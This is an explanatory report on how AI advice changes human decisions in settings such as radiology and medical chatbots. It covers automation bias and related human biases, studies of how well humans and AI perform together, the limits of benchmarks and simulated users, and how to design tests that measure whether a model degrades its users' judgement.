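# Testing human judgement in human-AI decision systems

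## How a model's advice changes the judgement of the person using it

In a decision-support system, a model gives advice on a case and a person makes the final decision. Hospitals use these systems to help read scans, public agencies to assess benefit claims, and armed forces to sort intelligence. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom and then decides whether to see a doctor is in much the same position. In all these settings, the quality of the decision depends on both the person and the model, and having the model may change how the person judges. Testing human judgement means studying people like the real users to find out whether the model changes their judgement and, if so, whether it improves it.

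A radiologist examines a chest scan for signs of a tumour. The model circles one region and labels it "suspicious, 82%". The radiologist looks at the region, perhaps looks over the rest of the scan, and writes a report. The human input has three parts. The radiologist forms their own judgement from the image and the patient's history, decides whether to accept the model's advice, and gives the model information. If nobody enters the patient's earlier surgery, for example, the model may classify a scar as a growth.

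An unaided judgement is one a radiologist makes without access to the model. An aided decision is the final decision they make with the model's advice available. Degradation occurs when the model's presence measurably lowers the quality of the human input. This can happen even while decisions improve. A radiologist who stops looking at scans and copies a very good model may well produce better reports than before, but will no longer catch the model's mistakes.

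### What researchers found before modern AI

The worry is much older than today's models and comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Its best-known statement is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever they know how to automate. The operator is left with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

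Monitoring an automated plant and taking over when something goes wrong are both harder than running the plant by hand. An operator who takes over needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. But manual skill fades without use, and people learn how a plant behaves only by working it and seeing the results, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may now be a beginner. Monitoring is hard because it requires sustained attention. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

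Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking an operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator. She applied the same reasoning to advice. People who follow a computer's instructions get "no practice in being 'intelligent'" and react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves. Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies and her knowledge of real plants, so it gives no rates. Some of it concerns physical control and has little to do with reading scans, but the problem of checking a machine that may be better than the checker applies directly.

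Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. People can use automation too little as well as too much, and in 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures separate names. In their scheme, *use* is simply the operator's choice to turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped. (They added *abuse*, for designers and managers who automate a function without regard for what it does to human performance.)

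False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers often overlook how many to expect when the condition is rare. Suppose that one scan in 200 contains a tumour, and that the software flags 95% of the scans with tumours and 5% of those without. Out of 2,000 scans, ten contain a tumour, and the software flags nine or ten of them along with about 100 healthy scans. A radiologist who sees about ten false flags for every true one has a fair reason to start ignoring flags, and will then ignore the true ones too.

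Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran the clearest experiments on misuse. They studied what they named automation bias, the tendency to use automated advice instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. They looked for commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's 1998 report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges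 and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 with no announcement | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | does not apply |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
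| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The study became famous for the results in the first two rows. Students who knew that the gauges were infallible still followed the aid against the gauges about two times in three, and 23% of them did so on all six occasions. The last two rows, which deserve equal attention, show that the aid added about 11 correct responses on the events where it worked and lost about six on the twelve where it failed, so the students who had it did better overall. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a magazine account of the published study, reported the error rates but not the overall gain.

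The students who did a few simulated flying tasks were not pilots, but the same researchers also ran simulated flights with professional crews. According to Aviation Today, the cockpit display showed a false message about an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down because of it. The researchers had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message would not be enough on its own.

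Because of that gap between what people do and what they report doing, interviewing users may be a poor way to test a system. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots of computerised cockpits were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, and it may just mean that careful people feel responsible.

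Skitka had 144 more students do a similar task, some alone and some in pairs, and the pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary instructions to 2.59, but nothing the experimenters tried reduced omission errors.

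### From the suggestion to the decision

Several things can lead the radiologist to agree with the model between the circle appearing on the scan and the signing of the report, and more than one can happen at once.

A model's suggestion can lead people to look for less evidence, because accepting it takes little effort, while checking it takes time, for example to open last year's scan for comparison. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this extra effort matters. In the study, 2,784 people checked figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one, and this group made fewer corrections and missed more errors. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect, which suggests that ordinary incentives may not outweigh even a small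 amount of extra work.

**Anchoring on the suggested answer.** A radiologist who searches thoroughly may still end up too close to the model's answer. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure the pull of advice with a ratio, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

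If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the model's estimate is 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. The pathologist moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the model's estimate. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it fully.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 28 pathology experts, who judged 20 images unaided and then, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The analysis treated each final estimate as a weighted average, and the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. Its weight rose further when the experts had to hurry. Rosbach and colleagues take this as confirmation of anchoring bias, which seems a little hasty. If two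 estimates are independent and about equally good, averaging them is sensible, and the researchers themselves mention that a weight of one half is generally rational. A large weight shows that the advice influenced the experts, but to call that influence bias, one has to know how often it moved them away from the right answer.

**Monitoring declines** over a run of cases. After a morning in which every circle was in the right place, the radiologist pays less attention to the regions with no circle. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that operators monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not fix it. A model that is very rarely wrong may reduce monitoring further.

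Bainbridge's argument about loss of practice now has some early clinical support. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of AI support.

**Deference to apparent authority.** People may follow a system because they assume that it knows better, or because they feel that the decision is now partly the system's. Aviation Today linked this to social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, with the computer as a member of the group. Consistent with this, students in Skitka's report who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people's attitude to AI, surveyed a week earlier, predicted performance better than any demographic trait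 did. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the difference may partly reflect something else, such as a general habit of checking.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

The literature uses several overlapping terms, which a tester needs to keep apart because they call for different tests. Rosbach and colleagues, for instance, treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias.

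*Automation bias* is a failure to look for or weigh evidence other than the model's advice. For example, the software circles a harmless nodule, and the radiologist orders a biopsy without opening a readily available earlier scan, which would show that the nodule has not changed in five years. This is a commission error. If the software had missed a real tumour and the radiologist had therefore reported a clear scan, it would be an omission error.

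*Complacency* is failing to monitor the system itself because it seems to be working. For example, a software fault at eleven o'clock stops the program from analysing half of each scan, and the radiologist, busy with phone calls, does not notice until the afternoon.

In *anchoring*, a person's estimate shifts towards a number they have seen, which can happen even when they examine the case carefully. Suppose the software gives the width of a nodule as 14 millimetres. A radiologist who would have measured 9 millimetres without the software measures carefully and writes 12. A number from a colleague, or even an irrelevant number, can have the same effect.

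*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, in which people reject a model's advice even though following it would give better decisions. Last week the radiologist saw the software label an ordinary blood vessel as a tumour, and now dismisses its circles, including the many correct ones. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and others which showed that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms humans overall. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of the United States Military Academy with the general public, argues that aversion can do as much harm in practice as automation bias. Aversion gets less attention because AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods, which encourage overreliance, rather than obvious failures.

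A person can agree with a model without relying on it too much, and can also be wrong to disagree, as when a radiologist overrules a correct model.

### How much harm, and how much help

Advice often improves decisions. The pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment did better with the AI than without it, although they all worked unaided first, so some of the gain could come from practice. They also abandoned a correct estimate in favour of wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues compare this with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical systems raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. Both the benefit and the harm come from following the model's advice, and which is larger depends on how often the model is wrong and whether the person can tell.

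In the most recent broad summary, Bengio and colleagues report that evidence of automation bias has accumulated for tasks that people do with generative AI, including one study in which a chatbot that helped participants write also shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. The size of the effect and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, and the summary gives no general figure that a hospital could use. Few studies have yet followed users over long periods. Finding out whether a particular system degrades its users' judgement, and whether the gains outweigh the loss, requires measuring that system with those users.

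## Why the model's accuracy does not predict the quality of the decisions

The figure a hospital is most likely to see before buying a decision-support system is the model's accuracy, which the developer measured without any users. Lee (2026) objects in *From Accuracy to Readiness* that this figure leaves out every case in which someone had the right answer and dropped it after seeing the model's answer.

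Suppose two hospitals use the same model, which is right on 90 scans out of 100. The radiologists at hospital A keep 98% of its right answers and correct 60% of its errors, while those at hospital B keep 90% and correct 20%.

| | Right answers kept | Errors corrected | Correct decisions per 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 98% of 90 = 88.2 | 60% of 10 = 6 | 94.2 |
| Hospital B | 90% of 90 = 81 | 20% of 10 = 2 | 83 |

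Hospital A reaches about 94% and hospital B 83% with exactly the same model. If the radiologists at B were right on 85 scans out of 100 before the model arrived, it has cost them two correct reports in every hundred. The general formula is:

accuracy of aided decisions = a × k + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the model's accuracy, k is the share of its right answers that users keep, and r is the share of its errors that they correct. (Replacing a wrong answer with a different wrong answer does not count as a correction.)

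A 90% model gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so overruling 1% of the right answers cancels the benefit of correcting 9% of the errors. Overruling right answers does more harm as the model improves. If hospital A bought a model that was right on 99 of 100 scans and its radiologists behaved as before, they would reach 97.6%, less than the model alone. Hospital B, with a model that was right on 95 of 100, would reach 86.5%, still well below what A achieved with the weaker model. In practice the radiologists' behaviour would probably change, since people tend to monitor a model less when it is rarely wrong. That makes k and r even harder to guess without testing users.

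### How people and models have performed together

On average, people with a model do better than people without one, but not as well as whichever of the two is better alone. The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' g:

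g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it is 10 percentage points, a Hedges' g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. Hedges' g includes a small correction for experiments with few participants.

On average, human-AI combinations performed better than people alone (g = +0.64) but worse than the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the standard deviation were 10 points, the combinations would score 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better performer. A developer can therefore truthfully report only the gain over people alone, even when users reject much of the system's good advice.

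One set of tasks in the collection closely resembles the example of the two hospitals. For both tasks below, the researchers drew participants from the same pool, gave them the same interface, and used AI systems that were right 73% of the time.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

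Nobody could have predicted either figure in the last column from the 73%. The same pattern held across the whole collection, where the combination beat both people and AI alone when people were the better of the two (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and arithmetic may explain part of the pattern. In a yes-or-no task, a person who is less accurate than the model is wrong in most of their disagreements with it, so overruling it helps only if they can identify the cases where they are right.

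The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better (g = +0.19). The average for creation tasks came from only 34 results and could easily be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creating something often involves routine filling-in, which people can leave to the AI while they supply the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers. Decision-support systems usually work this way.

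Results varied widely around the averages. Nearly all of that variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than from chance, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system. The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most used older kinds of AI that did not generate text or images.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, covers generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Strikingly, this shortfall remained even though the models were much more capable, but the estimate of its size rests on only 171 results because most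 of the experiments did not include a test of the AI alone. Humans checked only a small part of the agents' work, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

In the earlier analysis, showing people the AI's reasons made no significant difference, but in the newer one it was associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 370 older results and found better joint performance in experiments that gave explanations and also told people whether their decisions had been right. These findings don't establish cause, but they suggest that the shortfall depends partly on how people learn to use a system, which a developer can change.

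The benefit of AI support varies widely across medical trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of trials with clinicians, reports the clearest successes in detection. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when AI supported mammogram reading and 5.0 with standard reading. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, software that pointed out growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

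In a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to the chatbot model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, so it would be rash to conclude that doctors cannot benefit. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 physicians who assess skin conditions became more accurate with a model's help but also relied on it when it was wrong. Even where law or safety requires a person to make the decision, testing the model alone is worthwhile because it shows how much of its good advice users fail to turn into good decisions.

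### What people give the model

In the arithmetic above, the model's accuracy was fixed and only the users' response to the model varied. Often users also affect the accuracy, because the model has only the information they give it.

Ultrasound is a good example because the person holding the probe makes the image that the software analyses. *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) had 20 medical students and doctors at a Copenhagen hospital scan the same five patients, each with a lump in the thyroid gland. Each operator had ten minutes per patient. They examined the lump, gave their own assessment, and then froze the image that they thought showed it best. Software called S-Detect analysed the frozen image and labelled the lump "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". The operator could then revise the assessment.

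The software was right 71.3% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% with some operators to 100% with others. Each patient stayed at one station with one machine, so the differences for a given patient came from the operators' images. The software gave the right answer to 55% of the operators for one patient with a benign lump, and to 15% for the only patient with cancer.

The range from 40% to 100% may not mean that some operators were much better than others at working with the software, because each had only five patients. The software was always right about two of the patients, so nobody could score below 40%. Given its success rates on the other three, about one in 26 equally skilled operators would score 40% and about one in 13 would score 100%. A range this wide is therefore unsurprising among 20 operators. Experience did not explain the range, since the software was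 74.4% accurate on the students' images and 72.2% accurate on the senior doctors' images. The trial does show convincingly that a different image of the same lump can reverse the software's answer.

On balance, the advice did not help. Edström and colleagues inferred from each assessment whether the operator would recommend a biopsy, and compared this with the view of three experts. The recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before the advice and 69.3% after it. Operators changed 11 recommendations, seven from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Earlier studies found that S-Detect made junior doctors more accurate, but in those studies very experienced operators made the scans and picked the best images. A hospital relying on those studies would know how the software performs with an expert's images, which its junior doctors may not be able to produce.

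A chatbot works from the user's description instead of an image. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each had one large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) to help them. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which mostly meant web searches or health websites.

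When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better than the chatbot users at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing what to do.

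Part of the loss occurred before the user received any good advice.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The model that did worst alone had the highest figure in conversation, although the margins of error, about six points either way, overlap. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

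The rest of the loss occurred after the models gave their advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

People without training may not know which facts matter. *LexPilot* (2026), a study of legal advice in China, had 16 undergraduates read about a real civil case for two minutes and then describe it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the key details and the other students 68.1%, in messages of similar length. The sample is too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but they are consistent with the medical results and suggest that a test with trained users could overstate how well a system will serve the public.

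A system can ask questions to make up for some of what users leave out. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned people to versions of a symptom-assessment chatbot. Versions that asked follow-up questions were about 28% more accurate on average than one that left the user to decide what to mention.

The experiment by Bean and colleagues has drawn fair objections. In CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a Stanford researcher pointed out that people may talk differently about their own health than about an invented case. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had since phased out the model in the study and that its newer models were significantly better at health questions.

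Newer models still diagnose less accurately through conversation than from written cases. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested models released well after those in the British experiment. GPT Luna 6 diagnosed 83.9% of cases correctly when given them in writing, but 47.4% when it had to gather the information in conversation. With a transcript from the best interviewer among the models, it reached 56.3%. These results do not show how well the public would do with today's best chatbots. The gap may well have narrowed, but a higher score on written cases would be weak evidence of that.

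### Whether benchmarks or simulated users can replace people

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers have good reason to look for substitutes. One is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Another is a simulated user, a second language model told to play a patient or customer.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" in benchmarks. A benchmark question contains a case that somebody has already put into words, whereas a patient has to notice the symptoms, decide which ones to mention and describe them. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's account alone in 66 cases. Much of the work of diagnosis may therefore be done before a model sees the benchmark question.

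Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but participants using it had a success rate below 20%.

They then replaced the participants with simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. They were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Real people were no better at naming conditions in the scenarios that simulated patients found easy than in the others, so a developer could not have used the simulation to find where users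 would struggle.

The largest comparisons of simulated users with people come from customer service, where the user wants something done rather than advice on a decision, but they still help show whether a language model can imitate a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 airline and shop requests, all brought to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the simulated users were more polite than people, gave more information at once and rarely lost patience. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% were short, against 1.0% of those from GPT-4o. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic users. Instructing one model to behave more like the observed people made it resemble them less overall.

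Simulated users also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with real shoppers in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among the Americans, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second. Changing the model that simulated the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

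For decision support, the most relevant question is whether a simulated user accepts and rejects advice as a person would. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used an earlier study in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best language model's predictions of how often people relied on the AI were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its predictions of how reliance differed between subjects such as mathematics and law were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6. The paper tested only fairly small open models against one human study, so a stronger model might do better. But an error of 22.5 points is larger than the difference between hospitals A and B.

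The best evidence for simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which compared them with people in mathematics tutoring and document writing. When simulated users had profiles of real people's backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of AI assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That is good enough to help a developer discard weak versions of a system. However, the correlation covers only ratings, and a user can rate advice highly even if it leads to a bad decision. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) studied behaviour instead, and found large differences between 24 simulated users and real people in coding and writing tasks.

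Zhou and colleagues sensibly propose that developers use simulated users for quick, repeatable comparisons between many versions of a system, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the same version still performs best. For a decision-support system, those people would also need to resemble its real users, since a simulation cannot provide the missing k and r.

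## Stating what the test must show

A hospital testing whether a model makes its radiologists worse has to decide before anyone sees the results what to compare, which cases to use and how large a decline would matter. Otherwise, it can get almost any answer it likes by making those choices to suit the results.

### Degradation as a causal difference

Degradation is the difference that the model's presence makes to what people contribute:

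degradation = quality of human input without the model − quality of human input with the model

Both terms refer to the same kind of person judging the same kind of case, so only the model's presence differs. Last year's error rate is a poor substitute for the first term because the patients, staff and scanners may have changed since then. The error rate of colleagues who leave the software switched off is also a poor substitute, because they may already be more careful readers. A radiologist can read a given scan for the first time only once, so a test has to estimate one of the two terms from comparable people or comparable cases.

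The accuracy of aided decisions cannot simply stand in for the second term, since copying a good model keeps it high.

The answer also depends on how long people have used the model. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects. Each is defined as a difference in outcomes for the patient or other person concerned, but the same differences can be calculated for accuracy. Suppose that hospital B, from the earlier example, could see how its radiologists would read after six months under four histories of exposure to the model.

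| History of the radiologists | Correct decisions per 100 scans |
|---|---|
| Never had the model | 85 |
| Get the model today for the first time | 89 |
| Have had the model throughout | 83 |
| Had the model until today, when it was removed | 81 |

The *global effect*, 83 − 85 = −2, compares constant use with no use. The *immediate effect*, 89 − 85 = +4, is the effect of getting the model for the first time. The *habituation effect*, 83 − 89 = −6, is how six months of use have changed the way radiologists work with the model. The *skilling effect*, 81 − 85 = −4, compares radiologists who have just lost the model with radiologists who never had it. The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect.

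A one-day trial would have measured the +4 and supported adopting the model. Many trials share this weakness. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

### What can get worse

Human input has several qualities, and a model can damage one while leaving the others alone.

| Form of degradation | What it looks like in a radiologist |
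|---|---|
| Lower accuracy when the advice is wrong | Misses a tumour they would have found unaided, because the software marked the scan as clear |
| Poorer discrimination | Is less able to tell scans with tumours from healthy ones |
| Shifted threshold | Needs more evidence than before to call a scan suspicious, or less |
| Misplaced confidence | Feels surer of wrong answers, or less sure of right ones |
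| Loss of independent information | Repeats the software's view, so their agreement adds no evidence |
| Loss of skill | Reads less well when the software is unavailable |

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes a simple measure of accuracy under wrong advice. It subtracts the accuracy of people's initial decisions from the accuracy of their final ones, using only cases where the advice was wrong. Suppose radiologists end up right on 20% of the scans the software gets wrong. If their first judgements were right on 60% of those scans, the advice lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points. If their first judgements were right on only 25%, the advice lowered it by five points, and the main problem is that the scans were hard.

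Some loss of this kind is almost inevitable. In a yes-or-no task, wrong advice can hardly improve anyone's answer, so people who take any notice of the model will lose something on these cases unless they detect every error. Requiring zero loss would mostly reward people for ignoring the model. The hospital has to decide how much loss it will tolerate in return for gains on other cases.

A shifted threshold is easy to miss because overall accuracy may not change. Suppose a test uses 100 scans that contain tumours and 100 that do not. Without the model, the radiologists flag 80 of the tumours and 10 of the healthy scans. With it, they flag 90 and 20. They are right on 170 of the 200 scans both times. Their ability to tell the two kinds of scan apart has not changed either, but they have become more willing to flag a scan. If one scan in 200 contains a tumour in ordinary practice, then in every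 10,000 scans they would find five more tumours and raise 995 more false alarms. Whether that counts as degradation depends on how much harm a missed tumour does compared with an unnecessary follow-up, and people will find it much easier to agree on that before the trial than after it.

Losing independent information matters most when an organisation counts the person and the model as two separate checks. If the software misses 10% of tumours, the radiologist misses 20%, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 2%, but if the radiologist copies the software, both will miss 10%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI assistance is never the best arrangement when the person and the AI have much of the same information, and one of them should decide alone. This result depends on assumptions about how people combine evidence,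 so it doesn't predict what would happen in a real hospital, but it does give a reason to measure the overlap.

### Choosing the yardstick

A test can compare a person working with a model against the person alone, the model alone, the better of those two, or current practice, and the choice of comparison often determines the result.

Comparing the combined system with the person alone shows whether the model helps or harms its user, outcomes that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls augmentation and impairment. Comparing it with the model alone shows whether the person improves accuracy. The most demanding standard is complementarity, which requires the combined system to beat the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues showed in their meta-analyses that the average system does not meet this standard.

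Current practice is the most important baseline for whoever decides whether to buy the system, and it may differ from all the others. Suppose that two radiologists read every mammogram in a screening programme and together find 87% of cancers. One radiologist alone finds 80%, and one radiologist with the model finds 85%. The model improves on the single reader, but replacing the second radiologist with it would miss two more cancers in every hundred. The saving in staff might still justify the change, but that argument needs its own figures. In the medical chatbot experiment by Bean and colleagues, the control group could search the web as they would at home, which made the comparison much more informative than one with people who had no help.

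Doing better than the model alone is an easy test to pass when the model is weak. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release arrested people on a signature or require cash bail. The judge saw a risk-scoring formula's recommendation in a random selection of cases. Decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 75% when the judge had, but the judge's error rate did not change. The formula alone did worse than the judge at predicting who would miss a court date or commit a violent crime, and it tended to recommend bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. The judge and formula together therefore did better than the formula alone, even though its advice had no detectable benefit.

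*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two alternative criteria for successful oversight. The first is that the human and AI together perform better than the AI alone, and the second is that they perform no worse than the unaided human. A result can meet one criterion and fail the other.

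| | Person alone | Model alone | Together | Better than the model? | No worse than the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80% | 92% | 86% | No | Yes |
| Weak model | 80% | 60% | 72% | Yes | No |
| Similar abilities | 80% | 83% | 88% | Yes | Yes |

With the strong model, people do six points better than they would without advice, but six points worse than if they had followed it every time. With the weak model, they correct many of its errors but still do worse than they would have without it, as happened to the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment when the AI malfunctioned.

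If the criteria are joined by "or", a system only has to do better than the weaker of its two parts, which is a very low standard. If it has to meet both criteria, it must roughly match or beat the stronger part. An organisation that leaves the choice until after the trial has in effect chosen the lower standard.

The reason for having a person in the system should settle which criterion applies. Where the law requires a human decision, the model alone is not an option, and the test must show that the person does no worse with the model than without it. If the system could run by itself and the person is there as a safety net, the test must show that adding the person improves on the model alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding roles an overseer might have: taking over when the system fails, detecting and overriding its errors,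 or working with it so well that the two outperform either alone. A hospital that expects its radiologists to take over during a breakdown has to test them without the software, and if it claims that they catch the software's errors, it has to test them on cases the software gets wrong.

### Setting the pass mark

A trial that finds "no significant difference" has not shown that the model is harmless, because a small trial can easily miss a real loss. Medical researchers deal with this by setting a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept. If the margin is two percentage points, the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy has to lie above −2. An estimated change of zero with an interval from −5 to +5 therefore fails, while an estimated change of −0.5 with an interval from −1.5 to +0.5 passes.

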